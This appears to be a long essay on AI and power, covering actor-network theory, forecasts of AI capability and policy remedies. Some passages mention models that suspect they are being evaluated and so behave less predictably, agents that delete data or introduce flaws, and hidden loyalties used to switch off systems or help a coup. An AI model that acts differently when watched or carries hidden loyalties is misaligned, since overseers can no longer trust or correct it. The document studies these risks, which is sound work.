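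The retailer's chief executive already wanted profit, but her goal and her means both changed when the agent let her change the price of a kettle forty times a day, which she could not do before and may never have thought of wanting. This differs from group agency, because she and the software can change prices together without a procedure for reaching joint judgements.

Latour's account of how a shooting comes about leaves the question of guilt open. A court will sentence only the gunman, and the account gives the court no reason to do otherwise.

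### Three researchers and a bay full of scallops

In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Callon (1986) uses French scallop fishing to examine how a few people come to speak for many others. By the early 1970s, the catch in St Brieuc Bay was shrinking. Three marine researchers had seen the Japanese raise scallop larvae on underwater collectors, out of reach of predators, and hoped to do the same in France. Callon calls their attempt to fit everyone else into this project "translation" and divides it into four stages, which can overlap.

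1. Problematisation. The researchers tied everyone's interests to one question: do the larvae of the local species anchor themselves to a surface? Fishermen needed the answer to save their living, other scientists needed it to fill a gap in their knowledge, and the scallops' survival depended on it. The research became what Callon calls an obligatory passage point, because all of them apparently had to go through it to get what they wanted.

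2. Interessement, or keeping the others away from rival influences. For the larvae this meant fine nets that shut out starfish. For the fishermen's representatives it meant meetings and graphs of the falling stock.

3. Enrolment, in which each party takes on the part planned for it. The researchers found that larvae anchored best where currents were weak, and that collectors made of straw slowed their growth. Fellow scientists accepted the results on condition that the three acknowledged earlier work. The fishermen's representatives agreed without any discussion.

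4. Mobilisation, in which a small sample stands for everyone. About a hundred larvae represented all the scallops in the bay, and a few delegates represented all the fishermen. At a meeting in Brest in November 1974, three researchers spoke for both.

Then the project failed. In later years the collectors stayed empty, and one Christmas Eve a crowd of fishermen scooped up the young scallops the researchers were growing behind a concrete barrier. The delegates had promised that the fishermen would wait, but they could not hold them to it. The researchers had influence only as long as the larvae anchored and the fishermen held back, and they could not force either to happen.

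The supplier of the retailer's agent might go through similar stages. It persuades the chief executive that her problem is how fast her rivals change their prices, which makes its product the obligatory passage point. It connects the agent to her sales records and warehouse, then presents a chart of clicks as what "customers" want, although most customers never clicked on anything.

### Following a kettle through the company

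Applying the method to the retailer means picking one result, such as the price of a kettle, and tracing everything that helped produce it.

The chief executive asked for more profit. The agent needed a measurable target, so a consultant from the supplier entered profit per order over the next 30 days. That target leaves out the later sales from a kettle good enough to bring a customer back in five years, though nobody decided to exclude them.

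The agent next estimates demand from past sales. Suppose 40 people a day want the kettle but the warehouse receives only 25. The records show sales of 25, so the agent forecasts and orders that number. Its forecast then matches recorded sales every day, and the data omit the 15 people who left without a kettle.

Staff can override the agent only where the software allows it. The manager sees a supplier's price rise only if it is 3 per cent or more, a limit the consultant chose to keep her list short. The packers cannot change the schedule, but they have noticed that it allows more time for tasks they have done slowly in the past. Some now deliberately do those tasks slowly, much as Noble's machinists turned down their dials.

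The kettle maker sells through software too, and its software tries different prices and keeps whichever earn the most. Rises of 3 per cent often lead to an argument with the manager, but rises of 2.9 per cent never do, so the software raises the price by 2.9 per cent each month. After a year the retailer pays 41 per cent more for each kettle, and nobody at either company has looked at any of the increases.

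Someone with the owner-power view would point out that the kettle maker's shareholders gained at the expense of the retailer's, so one group of owners took money from another without planning to. Someone with the AI-power view would call this a small case of owners losing control, which is also true. But the chief executive could regain much of that control in an afternoon by adding a yearly limit and recording the orders she failed to fill. Someone with either view would have no reason to look for a number that a consultant typed in two years ago.

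These figures are invented and show only how this could happen. The shop run by Luna is a real but rougher example. Both the AI and the lab played a part in firing an employee there, so naming only one of them leaves out part of what happened. The lab's part matters more because its staff could have stopped the dismissal.

### Blame for the nearest person

Tracing a chain also shows when blame falls on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator in a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation.

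One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel went off when the control system sent the signal to shut the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. Misled by the light and other instruments, they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted. Early accounts focused on operator error. The presidential commission that investigated also considered the operators' actions a major factor, but it attributed them to poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room.

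The operators had some control, since they turned down the cooling, but they had no way to know what they were controlling. The retailer's manager is in much the same position when a list with nothing flagged looks like a month without price rises.

Doctorow's "accountability sink" benefits an employer, but Elish allows that the wrong person can also be blamed by accident. Misplaced blame is therefore poor evidence for the view that owners hold the power, unless someone can show who designed it, or at least who noticed it and did nothing.

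### One word for many systems

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied people's use of machines since the 1980s, thinks that much of the debate about AI and power starts from a mistaken assumption. In *The uncontroversial "thingness" of AI* (2023), she argues that even critics treat AI as a single, self-evident thing when they dispute its effects. On her argument, even discussing whether "AI" is good or bad for workers concedes too much, because it accepts that assumption. The word's vagueness helps those who sell the technology, because success in one area makes success in others seem likely. Suchman wants researchers to ask which techniques, data and institutions are involved in each case.

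Her objection applies to both main views. "AI takes power from people" and "owners take power through AI" both assume that AI is a single thing that either holds power or passes it to its owners. At the retailer, "AI" refers to a language model rented from one company, a scheduling program from another, a 3 per cent limit and a contract that makes all of them hard to replace.

People can easily credit the wrong part of a machine for what it does. One example is a sixteenth-century meat roaster that Latour remembers from his childhood, in the old hospital at Beaune. A small smiling figure seems to turn the spit by a little handle, but the turning is done by a heavy stone that the cook has wound up beforehand. Giving a shop's software a woman's name, Luna, may mislead customers in a similar way, although Luna does choose the stock.

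Suchman's advice has a drawback, because some of these systems have a lot in common. A researcher who studied each employer separately, for instance, could miss a bias in screening software that many of them use. The general term "AI" is useful when someone can name what the systems share, but many people make claims about "AI" without naming it.

### Does the description explain who dominates?

Winner attacked this style of research in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). His targets were sociologists of technology in general, including Latour and Callon. He complained that they explained in detail how a technology came about but took little interest in what it then did to people. In his view, they studied the groups that took part in its design, neglected those who had no say in it, and avoided judging whether the result was good.

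Some of this criticism of Callon's study is fair. Callon writes that the three researchers' origins and motives matter little at that point in the investigation. A political-economy critic would start with them, asking who paid for the research and who would own the scallops. An account of the retailer that opened with the agent's arrival could likewise describe every link without explaining why shareholders may install the agent while packers may not refuse it.

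Latour had answered part of the charge two years earlier. In his essay for Law, he argues that a full enough description is the explanation, and that "domination" names the result and so cannot also be its cause. His example is Kodak, the company of the American manufacturer George Eastman. By 1899 it had bought up rival patents and sold hundreds of thousands of cameras, and amateurs who wanted to take photographs had little choice but to buy from it. But professionals had rejected Eastman's roll film as worse than glass plates, and in the summer of 1887 he was planning for a mass market but had no camera to sell. Anyone who explains Kodak's rise by Eastman's power has to explain where he got that power. The same caution applies to today's AI companies, whose position looks more inevitable now than it did ten years ago.

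This reply doesn't address groups that have no voice. A researcher who followed only the people involved in choosing numerical control would have left out the machinists, whose absence was the most important fact about the decision. Noble found it because he already suspected that employers wanted control over their workers. Researchers can use the method to record such an absence, but it gives them no reason to look for one.

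The starting point matters for the same reason. Latour tells the hotel story from the manager's side, and admits this, so the guests appear as people to overcome. When Goodwin and Kuehn turned the story into a formal data model in *Latour's Hotel Keys*, they had to record whose perspective each programme of action expressed. They also complain that actor-network theory often lacks frameworks for comparing or reproducing results. It is worth tracing the retailer's kettle twice, once from the chief executive and once from a packer, because the two accounts could differ on who was resisting whom.

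### Can a scallop take part?

The sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley made a different objection in *Epistemological Chicken* (1992). Callon describes scallops and fishermen in the same terms, so that larvae "refuse" to anchor just as fishermen refuse to wait. Collins and Yearley asked how he knows what the scallops did. He is not a marine biologist and has to take the researchers' word for it, so a method meant to treat scientists as ordinary participants ends up relying on them as authorities.

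The difficulty is worse with AI agents. A sociologist who wants to know what an agent contributed to a price has to rely on logs written by the supplier's software and on engineers the supplier pays. New York City had the same problem when it asked Microsoft about the city's chatbot. A study that tries to treat people and software even-handedly could therefore easily end up repeating the supplier's version of events.

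Callon presents equal treatment as a rule for observers, who must use the same vocabulary for technical and social matters. He claims only that his terms are as valid as any others. On that reading he need not believe that scallops have intentions, and the rule stops researchers from deciding in advance that the interesting causes are all human. Latour is harder to defend on this point. He asks whether automatic door-closers are not our brethren and deserve consideration. He is more or less joking, but the joke obscures a difference that matters here. A researcher can describe the packer and the scheduling program as links in the same chain and still care only about the packer, because when the schedule changes, she can't pay her rent and the program is no worse off.

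Neither reply removes the dependence on experts. A researcher can reduce it by comparing the supplier's logs with the packers' own records.

### A method with one claim of its own

Actor-network theory is mostly a method, and its findings could support either main view. Suppose the retailer's shareholders replace the 30-day target with one that rewards customers who come back. If prices, orders and shifts change as the shareholders intended, they control the chain, however many machines are in it. If the supplier's contract forbids the change, or the staff who could rewrite the schedules have left, the shareholders own the chain but can't direct it. The answer might differ between the retailer, a hospital and an army.

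The method is much less useful for predicting what competition will do over thirty years. It traces existing links, and Kulveit and colleagues mostly worry about links that people will have removed by then. Tracing the links around a thousand kettles would also not support a conclusion about the whole economy.

Both sides would have to answer this approach's claim that power needs constant upkeep. "Domination is never a capital that can be stored in a bank," Latour writes. If he is right, owners keep control only as long as somebody goes on repairing the machines and renewing the contracts. He also rejects the idea that a technology can become irreversible and keep going on its own. Elsewhere he mocks moralists who fear autonomous machines and have never noticed "the throngs of humans necessary to keep a machine alive".

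That was a good answer to them in 1992, but it depends on the throngs of people who do the upkeep, and nothing in his theory requires those links to be human. He treats replacing a person with a thing as the most ordinary event in the history of technology. If software also wrote the repairs, ordered the parts and renewed the contracts, the result would still be a chain and, by his own account, would still hold power.

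## How much of the dispute turns on what AI can do, and how soon?

No software can yet do all of its own upkeep, and many people doubt that any ever will. The dispute is partly about whether AI is mostly hype or will soon do everything, but a few more years of progress or disappointment may not settle it. Doctorow says that bosses are buying systems that can't do the work, while Kulveit and colleagues, who theorize gradual disempowerment, assume systems that can do nearly all of it. Drago, Laine and Hadshar make the same assumption as Kulveit and colleagues, but they worry mostly about the people who will own those systems.

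### Ability, adoption and power

People called sceptics doubt different things. Some doubt that AI will be able to do most jobs. Others think it will, but that employers will take decades to adopt it. Still others doubt that doing the work would give AI any power over the people it works for.

In *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026), Doctorow doubts AI's abilities but calls the question of whether it can do your job a blind alley. He thinks what a machine does matters much less than whom it does it for and whom it does it to. But his forecast of a crash depends on AI disappointing its buyers.

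The best-known argument that AI will be adopted slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but slowly. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and the harms to resemble those of earlier technologies under capitalism, such as inequality.

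Narayanan updated the argument in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* He said that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics, and he accepted one version of the claim that AGI has already arrived, because today's models could transform the economy if everything around them changed. He describes four stages: better models, products built on them, early adoption, and adaptation, in which organisations rebuild their work around the technology. Adaptation is the slow stage, as it was with electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with electric power but left the rest of the building alone were disappointed. It took 40 years to work out that electricity could go wherever it was needed, so the whole factory could be laid out differently.

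Narayanan also doubts that more capable AI must make people less powerful. He compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls the crane but doesn't do the lifting. He thinks some problems have limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. In his examples, nobody will forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, and a new medical treatment may need 10 to 15 years of trials.

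Readers often accept one of these arguments and reject another. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many people find their framework useful for thinking about the economy but are unconvinced by what they say about safety.

### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) estimated in January that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown nearly sevenfold a year. Language models can now complete tasks that would take a skilled person more than a few minutes, so any prediction in 2023 that they never would was wrong.

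The horizon is much shorter if the model has to be dependable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its values from METR's data file, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent success and about 70 minutes at 80 per cent. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 61 hours.

Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can complete are not equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This means that growth in task length overstated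 some of the early progress and understated some of the later progress.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are still growing fast and are becoming harder to measure. One difficulty is that models may notice they are being tested. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, quotes Anthropic as saying that its newest models say more often than any of its other recent ones that they suspect they are being evaluated, and that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

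In Narayanan's own research on reliability, his team studied roughly two years of models from three leading companies and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 per cent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks, in which case an employer can give it only those. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, in which case somebody has to check everything.

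OpenAI's latest figures show why the distinction matters. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's claim that, in a test of analysts' work, its new model correctly answered 62.5 per cent of the questions on all five attempts. A model with a 91 per cent chance of success on each attempt at every question would get about that result, because 0.91 to the fifth power is about 0.62. So would a model that always got five questions in eight right and always got the other three wrong. The retailer's chief executive could safely leave the second model alone with the questions it always gets right, but she could not safely leave the first alone with any question, even though it is right far more often overall.

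Real work is also messier than a test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that top its index of AI ability. The tasks come from one employer, but the result is recent and the models are among the best.

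There is now strong evidence that AI can do long, well-specified tasks, but much weaker evidence that it can do a whole job without supervision.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest recent evidence for rapid progress comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR's team had not expected a large effect, so wishful thinking is less likely to have shaped the estimate. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most for forecasting.

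In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam examines figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the tasks they can hand over are far shorter than forecasts based on METR's tests imply. The length of the tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts predicted. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, because it has not released the same detail. His finding and METR's can both be true, since a laboratory could improve its models twice as fast with the help of AI that still needs a person to step in every hour or so.

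These results matter to the argument about adoption because an AI laboratory doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt its product. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, names this as the main disagreement. It predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will make any list of AI's limitations irrelevant.

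Narayanan replies that "self-improvement" could mean almost anything. At one extreme, a model tries thousands of small changes to its design and keeps those that work, which software has done for years. At the other, it replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. His team tested agents on research questions that people had already answered but not yet published. A list of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays summarises the finding from two case studies, which is that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Narayanan also argues that even a brilliant model would have to learn some things outside the laboratory. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, his debate with Ajeya Cotra, she illustrates his reasoning with self-driving cars, which have to learn from failures on real roads, among people who may not want to be test subjects.

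He concedes that his framework holds only if no discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes future effects unlike past ones. A doubling of the pace at one company is not yet such a discontinuity, but one might begin that way.

### What employers have done so far

Programmers were among the first to use AI agents heavily, so they are a good test of how quickly AI's abilities change employment. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) cite a study of 100,000 developers in which agents increased the amount of code written eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. They explain the gap by dividing the job into deciding what to build, building it, and taking responsibility for the result. Agents have sped up the building, which was perhaps a third of the job.

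New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a reason. In the first full year more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked it. By late May 2026 one company had, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 dismissed workers. Companies fill in the form themselves and may prefer not to tick the box. But in one survey 59 per cent of American hiring managers admitted to playing up AI's role when they explain layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better than money trouble. Research by Federal Reserve economists, however, found that the number of American software engineers is still growing, but by about 3 percentage points a year less than it would have without AI.

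One figure cited by Narayanan and Kapoor supports Doctorow's case at least as much as their own. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 per cent had made large staff cuts because of what they expected AI to do, and only 2 per cent because of AI they had actually installed. That is evidence against rapid replacement, but also good evidence that people can lose their jobs to expectations of AI before it works. Doctorow also expects hospitals to use AI as a reason to dismiss most of their radiologists, but Narayanan reports that radiologists have adopted AI eagerly and that there are now more of them.

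So the doubt about speed has held up fairly well among ordinary employers. The "won't" in the essay's title is a stronger claim than its evidence supports, since that evidence covers one profession up to mid-2026.

None of this evidence shows whether AI's ability brings it power. That depends on whether owners keep paying for supervision once they can drop it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe programming records in which unsupervised agents introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of people working alone, which is a strong reason to supervise them. They also mention the developer Simon Willison, who is mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning from supervising agents. They think stories of agents deleting a company's data make the news because such carelessness is rare, but concede that nobody has good figures on whether it is spreading.

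Narayanan thinks the change will take decades, but he shares some of the other camp's fears about who or what will be in charge. He thinks a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be "already dystopian", whether or not the AI was aligned. He warns that using agents as black boxes leads people to give up control gradually, and that if researchers let AI review their papers, AI will in effect choose the direction of science. He expects politics and law to prevent the worst of this.

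### Two separate probabilities

The chance that owners lose control to very capable AI is the chance that AI able to replace people almost everywhere arrives, multiplied by the chance that owners lose control to it if it does. Three imaginary people might estimate these chances as follows.

| | Such AI arrives | Owners lose control if it does | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 50% | 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% |
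| Ben | 80% | 5% | 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% |
| Clara | 80% | 50% | 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% |

Anna and Ben are almost equally worried, but for opposite reasons. If a new model led Anna to conclude that such AI was 80 per cent likely, her total would rise from 5 per cent to 40, and she would agree with Clara. The same news would barely affect Ben's total, which would rise only from 4 per cent to 5 even if he became certain that such AI was coming. To change his mind, Clara would have to persuade him about oversight, competition and what ownership is worth.

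Ben's view has a real counterpart in Davidson, who expects wages to disappear and thinks the owners of AI will probably keep control of it. So different views of AI's capabilities can explain why Anna disagrees with Clara, but not why Ben disagrees with her. Someone who doubts AI's capabilities also needn't think owners are in control, since Marx thought competition ruled mill owners long before there were computers.

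Multiplying the two probabilities leaves out the chance that owners lose control to AI that is nowhere near replacing everyone, for instance by dismissing staff they can't get back. The probabilities may also depend on each other, because AI that arrives suddenly gives people less time to prepare.

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, to assume either slow or rapid progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow, and 10 per cent if it was rapid. The estimate was five times higher with rapid progress, but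 the median expert still thought such a catastrophe unlikely.

The institute also asked about authoritarian rule, which is closer to what the owner-power view predicts. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight largest economies now classed as democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Without that assumption, the experts expected little change. Neither question covered whether the people in charge would still control their AI, so the answers don't favour Ben or Clara.

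Narayanan and Kapoor object to assigning any probability to AI catastrophe, and in a 2024 essay they call the practice "pseudo-quantification". Their objection is fair against anyone who would set policy by Clara's 40 per cent, but it is weaker against invented figures used only to keep two disagreements separate.

### If it comes in 2028, or in 2050

People disagree widely about when such AI will arrive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, thinks superintelligent AI researchers might exist within a year, but adds that they might not. Narayanan thinks humanlike AI is a very long way off, though he calls his reasons hypotheses that need testing.

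The expected date changes what deserves attention first. A political-economy critic who expected such AI in 2028 would want to know who controls the few leading laboratories now, since those people might soon need nobody else. If she expected it in 2050, she would look first at the packers' pay and hours, because many more people will work under today's kind of software before anything better replaces it. She would blame the owners in both cases. A gradual-disempowerment theorist who expected it in 2028 would look at what the laboratories and armed forces are already handing over to AI. If he expected it in 2050, he could spend years studying how firms lose the ability to overrule their systems, but he would still expect them to lose it.

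Slower progress is not clearly safer, though. It gives legislatures and unions time to respond, but it also gives competition time to weaken cautious owners, who took about 50 years to lose their majority in the earlier example. Narayanan expects adaptation to last for decades, but in that stage organisations rebuild themselves around AI, and they may then find it very hard to go back.

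## Which remedies follow from each diagnosis, and where do they conflict?

If a law requires human judgement in a retailer's decisions, a retailer that dismissed its buyers years ago may have nobody left to exercise that judgement. Most remedies therefore have to be introduced early, while people still disagree about which problem they are trying to solve.

### Giving other people a hold over owners

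If owners are the problem, the remedy is to make them answer to other people or give up some of their gains. Competition law lets courts block mergers and break up companies, which can give customers more choice. A retailer that could rent its AI agent from any of five suppliers, for example, could leave one that refused to explain how the agent worked. Collective bargaining lets workers win terms that none of them could get alone, because they can threaten to stop work together. Taxes take part of the owners' gains but leave them in control of the AI systems.

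Someone with the AI-power view would judge these measures by whether they increase or reduce the pressure on firms to delegate to AI. Five suppliers competing for the retailer's business have more reason than a single supplier to skip slow human checks. A union agreement covering ten rival retailers would reduce the pressure, because none of them could get ahead by dropping the checks. But the agreement would last only as long as the retailers needed the union's members.

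Rules on algorithmic management address a narrower problem. Workers often can't find out why software made a decision about them, or get anyone to change it. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024 for people who work through apps such as Uber's. A platform must tell them which data its systems use and how much weight each main factor has, and must do so before making changes that affect their working conditions. Only a human may decide to suspend or close someone's account. A worker who asks for a review must get a written answer within two weeks, and the platform may not punish its reviewers for overruling the software. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must also pay, within reason, for an expert to help their representatives examine a new system, which is help that Norway's metalworkers had to arrange for themselves.

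The directive also presumes that people are employees if the platform directs and controls their work. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), the European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly treat about one in five of their workers as self-employed. The EU has some 43 million platform workers, so that would be eight to nine million people without a minimum wage or sick pay.

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. The Commission can take late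 governments to court, but the threat may not worry them much. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million, roughly 40 cents per inhabitant, for its delay over a directive on whistleblowers. In late November 2026, Human Rights Watch found that Germany had not even published a draft law on platform work.

The directive does not protect the Uber drivers whose pay fell in Britain, because Britain has left the EU. If it did apply, it would entitle them to an explanation of how the software set their pay, but it would not limit the company's share of the fare. The directive also does not cover the retailer's packers, because they do not work through a platform.

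California's new law does cover ordinary employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that employers may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must check the result against the underlying data or other evidence, such as a personnel file, and the employer may not use a result the reviewer cannot confirm. The law does not define "primarily", so an employer can avoid these duties by arguing that a manager made the decision and the software only helped.

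Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, complaining that it would require notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill also covered hiring, promotion and the assignment of work, and it protected independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). Under the version that passed, a packer has some protection if software recommends her dismissal, but probably none if it cuts her shifts week by week until she leaves.

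The law would have changed little at Andon Market in San Francisco, where people reviewed the agent Luna's recommendation to dismiss an employee before acting on it, though they would probably also have had to give the employee written notice. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* that AI must remain "a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around". But requiring a person to approve each dismissal doesn't ensure human control. A reviewer who received 60 recommended dismissals in an eight-hour day would have eight minutes for each. The European directive requires "sufficient human resources" for oversight but doesn't specify how many people.

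### Limiting what AI systems may decide

If control is passing to AI systems, alignment research is the most direct remedy, but "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that it is not enough. The paper also suggests laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, keep AI out of some fields and restrict what AI systems may own. It proposes taxing AI-generated revenue and using some of the proceeds to subsidise human work in important sectors. Legal limits on delegating to AI can work even when one firm's caution would not, because they also bind the firm's rivals.

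The same theorists expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more a limit costs firms, the more they gain by evading it. Suppose the retailer could save £2 million a year by illegally dropping human checks, and inspectors catch one offender in ten each year. The fine would have to exceed £20 million to make obeying the law cheaper. If better agents raise the saving to £20 million, the fine would have to exceed £200 million, or inspectors would have to catch many more offenders. These fines also wouldn't apply to a foreign rival whose government has set no limit.

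In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps toward slowing down together in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. A company can take that step alone, but the second requires its rivals to take part, and a competition authority may regard an agreement among rivals to slow down as a cartel.

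On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that falls behind can stop complying. The critics have reason to discount it because owners are policing themselves, and the gradual-disempowerment theorists have reason to discount it because competition can undo it. The usefulness of outside evaluators depends on how freely they can publish. When METR investigated Anthropic, the company removed part of the analysis before publication.

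### Dividing control of obedient systems

Perfectly obedient AI would make things worse if the danger is a ruler or executive who no longer needs other people's help. The remedies in that case are to give many people access to capable AI, test systems for hidden loyalties, and divide control over them. Hadshar wants several branches of government to have the best systems. A court could then examine a president's case for emergency powers without relying on the president's AI.

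Hadshar told Qureshi that some of these checks may move power from one group to another without spreading it. Tests for hidden loyalties make it harder for a company to stage a coup. But they would also remove a protection against governments, because a well-meaning company might have planted a hidden loyalty so that it could switch off its systems if a government used them to seize power. Government oversight of laboratories has the same drawback, since it restrains the companies but gives officials a chance to abuse their position.

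The case of the well-meaning company is easier to resolve than she suggests. Its systems could openly refuse illegal orders from anyone, including the company itself. Inspectors could then check that they did, and nobody would need to trust a secret mechanism, though much would still depend on who controlled the courts.

### One national project

A government could merge its country's leading laboratories into a single project. This would end the race between them, so a director could spend another three months on testing without losing customers. Negotiations with another country might also become easier, because fewer parties would have to agree and inspectors would have fewer sites to watch.

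It would also give a few people exclusive access to the best systems, which is one way an AI-enabled coup could happen. A researcher who refused to help plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system could no longer move to a rival laboratory in the same country. And the race with other countries would continue, perhaps faster once armies were running it.

The usual safeguard is to require several bodies to approve each important use. Suppose five bodies must agree, and each would approve an abusive order half the time. If they decide independently, all five will approve it only about 3 per cent of the time. The same rule delays good decisions, since five bodies that each approve a good proposal 90 per cent of the time will all approve it only 59 per cent of the time. If they all take advice from the project's own AI, their decisions are no longer independent, and an abusive order might pass nearly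 half the time. A national project would therefore be much safer if the bodies checking it used AI from an outside source, but a complete merger would leave no outside source.

### Models that anyone can copy

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. When a developer publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the model. The retailer could then run its agent on its own machines and keep the version it had tested, even if the supplier changed the product. A would-be dictator would also no longer be the only person with a capable system.

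But a developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them. If a model turns out to help people make weapons, or to deceive its users, the developer can fix the next version but cannot delete the old one from other people's computers. Users can also remove safeguards. *How to Count AIs* cites a version of a released OpenAI model from which members of the public had removed most of the protections. Legal limits on delegation would also be harder to enforce if anyone could run an agent privately.

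Open weights may also spread power less than they appear to. A cloud company and a public library can download the same model, but the company can run a million copies and the library perhaps ten. If power comes from the number of AI workers someone commands, it stays with the owners of the computers.

A compromise would be for the developer to let many independent bodies use its newest models on its own computers, and to publish the weights of older models after longer testing. The developer could still withdraw a dangerous system, but it could also cut off a newspaper investigating it.

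### An income from the state

If wages disappear, governments can tax the owners of AI and give everyone an income. People could then buy what they need, but they could not resist cuts to the payments by withholding their work. Gradual-disempowerment theorists argue that this moves the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would depend on the government for income when it no longer depended on them for taxes.

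*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals by how much control they give people over the machines and companies that produce income. A universal basic income gives people the least control. They receive cash and can vote for politicians who tax and regulate firms. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares, so it can also vote at company meetings and still receives dividends if a firm moves abroad. Under universal basic capital, each person owns shares directly, perhaps with restrictions on selling them.

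In the most extreme proposal, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen some machinery with a switch that can shut it down or even destroy it. They acknowledge that this might sound cartoonish and that badly designed switches would be very dangerous. The aim is to restore something like the strike, so that people who could once stop production by staying at home could stop it by turning off their share of the robots.

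The case for going beyond cash resembles von Knebel's argument that workers won the vote when industry needed them. Factories also brought them together in cities, where it was easier to organise. Without that need for workers, welfare states might not last. Trammell and Ho suspect that this is too fatalistic, since nearly every rich country already supports old and disabled people whose work employers do not value much. That is good evidence that governments can be generous, but weaker evidence about a society without workers, because today's pensioners vote alongside workers who expect to grow old and who can still strike.

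People could also use a basic income to buy shares, so it isn't obvious that the state should buy shares for them. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why it might be better if the state did. People used to living on wages may save too little. Concentrated control of capital could harm everyone, including those who would never have bought shares. And a state may be able to invest more cheaply than millions of small savers, especially if only large investors can buy into private firms.

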